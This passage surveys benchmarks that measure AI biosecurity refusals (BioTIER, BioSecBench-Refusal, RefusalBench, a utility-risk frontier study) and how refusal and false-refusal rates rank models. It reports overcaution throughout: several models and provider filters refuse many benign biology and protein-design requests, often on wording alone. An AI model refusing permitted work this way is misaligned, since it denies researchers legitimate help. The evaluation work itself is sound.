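J is 1 for a perfect safeguard and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds of request equally often, whether it refuses everything or nothing. If the model would answer every request without its safeguard, J equals the difference in differences used for unlearning. Refusal rates have no 25% guessing floor to correct for.

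As in tests of unlearning, the hazardous and benign requests should ideally differ only in hazard. Matching their wording matters most here, because a filter that blocks every message containing the word "virus" will look accurate if only the hazardous requests contain it. This is hard to do, though, because a request's wording is usually what makes it hazardous. The requests should also be equally difficult, since a model may decline a hard request because it cannot do the task.

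### BioTIER and its three sets

SecureBio released *BioTIER* in July 2026. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | No ordinary user |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
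| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary | Everyone |

Before writing the prompts, the team defined the sets by biosecurity impact, potential for misuse and scientific necessity, then divided each into themes. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and experts wrote more prompts to fill them. The middle set resembles WMDP's yellow level, but SecureBio wants verified researchers to keep access to it.

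The benign set has 24 themes with six prompts each. Ten themes, such as pathogen evolution and biosafety rules, are close to the boundary and serve as the adjacent control. The other 14, on subjects such as biochemistry and immunology, serve as the general control.

SecureBio gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. A request blocked by the provider's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A full answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general background in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. The graders did not judge whether answers were correct.

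On the two hazardous sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, both among the strictest models on the hazardous sets, answered the fewest benign prompts, at 76.3% and 78.7%.

The next table breaks down the errors of these two models. A prompt counts as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs.

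| | Most dangerous set, answered | Dual-use set, answered | Benign near the boundary, refused | Other benign biology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 249 (4%) | 3 of 149 (2%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17 of 249 (7%) | 3 of 149 (2%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

False refusals were concentrated near the boundary, much as collateral loss is after unlearning, so the paper describes them as a boundary classification problem. This description is mostly fair, but Sonnet 4.6 also refused about one in eight prompts on subjects well away from the boundary, including three of the six on protein engineering.

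Neither model was stricter with the most dangerous set than with the dual-use set. A single theme, which the paper does not name, accounts for more than half of the dangerous prompts that each model answered. Both models refused nearly everything else in the two sets, so their refusals barely reflected SecureBio's distinction between the sets.

The hazardous and benign prompts are not closely matched. SecureBio acknowledges that the benign ones are generally shorter and more conceptual. A model could therefore score well by refusing long, practical requests and answering short, general ones, without recognising hazard. The benign theme on laboratory techniques includes detailed practical problems, but six prompts are too few to show whether a model is doing this.

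Scores also change after release, because developers adjust their safeguards. SecureBio retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Their benign scores changed by no more than about two points, which is good evidence that Gemini's safeguards had improved and not just become stricter on all prompts.

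The benign score can also change, so an evaluator should measure both rates on the same day. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Even then, it answered far fewer than any of the 52 models in the original paper.

### When the hazard is in the data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks and 46 hazardous ones. The routine tasks come from published research, and many contain words that sound risky. The hazardous tasks are fictional and worded to look ordinary. An agent can recognise the hazard only by analysing the attached data.

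This design deliberately makes the routine tasks sound more dangerous than the hazardous ones. A safeguard should refuse more of the hazardous tasks if its refusals depend on the biology, and more of the routine tasks if they depend on the wording.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 pairings of a model with agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its J was negative. The gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the agent reasoned about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%.

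Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on surface wording than on biology. They base this partly on a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks across the pairings. This is weak support, because differences in general strictness alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose three models refuse 10%, 20% and 30% of routine tasks and 50%, 60% and 70% of hazardous ones. The two rates correlate perfectly, even though all three models distinguish hazardous tasks from routine ones well.

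The direction of the gap is much better evidence, since a filter that responds only to wording would produce a gap in that direction. But nobody rewrote the same task in plainer language to see whether the refusals stopped, which would test the explanation directly. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which co-developed the benchmark, also acknowledges that the original results could not separate the filters' performance from other effects of the system.

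In a second version of the test, the agents only had to judge whether a task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a tentative sign that reasoning helps. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%, so being asked to judge may simply have made it more cautious.

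The authors chose routine tasks likely to set off a filter, so the refusal rates on those tasks do not estimate how often scientists meet refusals in practice. The authors also do not claim that every routine task is perfectly safe, and a strict developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

### Why a single refusal rate misranks models

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did the opposite and kept the wording as constant as they could. They wrote 47 groups of three protein-design prompts, 141 in all. Within each group the task stays the same and only the target protein changes:

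- In the benign prompt, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- In the borderline prompt, it comes from an organism that requires biosafety level 3 or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- In the dual-use prompt, it comes from an organism under special US controls or at biosafety level 4, or it is a toxin.

The three tiers have similar prompt lengths, so a model cannot tell them apart by length. But in the paper's example group, the dual-use prompt labels its target as a regulated agent, and a model could refuse because of that label alone.

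The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and three other language models classified the replies. The table shows refusal rates in per cent for seven of the models, from highest overall rate to lowest. J compares the dual-use and benign tiers.

| | Overall | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 0.23 |
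| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 0.13 |

Ranking the models' safety by overall rate would put Kimi K2.6 first, although it barely distinguished a human protein from a dangerous one. Grok 4.20 came seventh by overall rate but had the highest J of all 19 models.

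The Claude Opus models show how an overall refusal rate could mislead a developer. Version 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Version 4.7 added refusals on 23 prompts, of which 21 were benign and two borderline. These raised the overall refusal rate from 75% to 91%, which a developer might mistake for an improvement in safety.

J also depends on which hazardous prompts are used. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those but only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so its J is 0.92 with the openly harmful set and 0.13 with the dual-use set. The fairer figure depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts at all. Database rules put them in this borderline tier, and some could come from a project to develop a treatment. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only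 independent expert labels could separate justified refusals from excessive ones in this tier.

False-refusal rates are just as sensitive to the choice of benign prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the benign prompts in BioTIER and 77% of those in RefusalBench. The type of task probably explains part of the difference. Even with human proteins, the Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

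The gap was even larger for Kimi K2.6, which refused 91.5% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench but no more than about 2% of those in BioTIER. It also refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Protein design alone seems unlikely to explain this gap. The two teams may have used services with different filters or scored the model's replies differently, so its RefusalBench result needs checking.

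Counting refusals also misses partial help. Nine of the 18 most advanced models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave hedged, incomplete answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64%. These answers might contain most of a method or almost nothing useful, and the study did not measure how much useful information they contained.

### Two models, three rankings

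The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 on the benign and dual-use tiers of RefusalBench can reverse depending on the measure used.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 81.7% | Sonnet 4.6 |
| False-refusal rate | 32.3% | 3.0% | Grok 4.20 |
| J | 0.677 | 0.787 | Grok 4.20 |
| Weighted error, with missed hazards counted twice | 32.3 | 39.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |

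J treats one percentage point of missed hazards as exactly as bad as one point of false refusals. The last row gives missed hazards twice the weight:

weighted error = 2 × (100 − sensitivity) + false-refusal rate

If missing a hazardous prompt counts twice as much as refusing a benign one, Grok 4.20's error score is 2 × 18.3 + 3.0, or 39.6. Sonnet 4.6 refuses 29.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts, and Grok 4.20 misses 18.3 points more of the hazardous ones, so their ranking changes at a weight of about 1.6. LatchBio also uses a weighted sum, of hazardous tasks refused and routine tasks completed, and ranks Grok 4.6 above every other model it has tested. Any such ranking depends on a judgement about which error is worse.

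Refusal rates also don't reflect how rare hazardous requests may be. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are hazardous and both models behave as they did in RefusalBench. Sonnet 4.6 would refuse all 10, along with about 3,230 harmless requests. Grok 4.20 would refuse about 8 of the 10 and about 300 harmless ones. Stopping two more hazardous requests would mean roughly 2,900 more false refusals. That could be worthwhile if a single answer might contribute to a catastrophe, but it would be hard to justify for requests with limited potential for harm.

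### Plotting usefulness against risk

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, avoids a single score. He describes each combination of model and safeguard by four measurements:

- accuracy on ordinary biology questions
- the share of legitimate requests on which the safeguard intervenes
- selectivity, the intervention rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on matched benign ones
- the share of WMDP-Bio questions for which the user still receives the correct answer

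One setting beats another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting beats form a *utility–risk frontier*. In an exploratory test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, a strict threshold intervened on 3.3% of legitimate questions and had a selectivity of 59.6 points, while a looser one intervened on none and had a selectivity of 21.3 points. Neither beats the other on these two measures, so a developer has to choose between them.

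Mahato also separates the provider's own refusals from those of a filter that a developer adds later:

total intervention rate = provider's refusal rate + (1 − provider's refusal rate) × added filter's rate on the remaining requests

An added filter cannot undo a provider's refusals, so the overall rate of intervention on legitimate requests cannot be lower than the provider's own refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate questions, so no added filter could have met Mahato's limit of intervention on at most 20% of legitimate requests.

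This accounting changed the interpretation of his main test. Two filters added to Claude Opus 4.5 met the limit on ordinary research questions and had selectivities of 51.1 and 55.3 points on the RefusalBench prompts. But the provider's refusals alone had a selectivity of 55.3 points, so the first filter made selectivity slightly worse and the second did not change it.

The result also depended on the benign control. The table shows how often the safeguards intervened on three sets of benign requests, in per cent:

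| | Ordinary research questions | Benign RefusalBench prompts | Benign half of 104 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 3.7 | 48.9 | 40.4 |
| Word-based filter | 0.0 | 44.7 | 29.8 |

The filters passed on the ordinary questions but failed badly on benign prompts matched to hazardous ones. Ordinary questions therefore have the same weakness as general controls in unlearning. The selectivity scores did not reveal the failure either. On the 104 new pairs, the word-based filter scored 61.5 points, the difference between its intervention rates on hazardous requests (91.3%) and benign ones (29.8%). Reporting the false-refusal rate beside the selectivity score prevents this failure from being overlooked.

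Mahato makes clear that his frontier does not measure real-world risk. A warning counts as an intervention even if all the dangerous detail remains in the answer. He tried using language models to judge what remained, but they correctly identified the direction of deliberate edits only 36–59% of the time, so he draws no conclusions about whether the filters removed dangerous content.

### What unlearning tests could borrow

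The most useful feature to borrow from refusal tests would be graded levels of hazard. Evaluators who pair a question about a harmless virus with one about a dangerous virus could add a borderline version, as in RefusalBench, to see how far the loss of knowledge spreads along the scale. Matched wording would also help, because unlearned models can fail on benign questions when hazardous terms appear nearby.

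Expert labels fixed before anyone sees the scores would reduce disagreements such as the one over whether introductory virology is a control or part of the target, but would not end them. In RefusalBench, designing a protein that binds to a toxin falls in the dual-use tier. Wintermute and colleagues use a similar request as an example of a routine task because it resembles work on antivenom, so a model that refuses such requests gains credit on one benchmark and loses it on the other.

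BioTIER's scoring would not work for tests of unlearning, because its graders check whether a model answers. An unlearned model that confidently gave false answers about virology would pass the benign control. Tests of unlearning need answer keys, as well as harder questions than tests of refusal use, to avoid ceiling effects.

Labels based on the purpose of a request don't carry over to unlearning either. A chatbot can explain a method to a verified virologist and refuse a stranger, but a model that has unlearned the method can't explain it to anyone. Experts would have to label the facts instead, including those that both a vaccine developer and an attacker would need.
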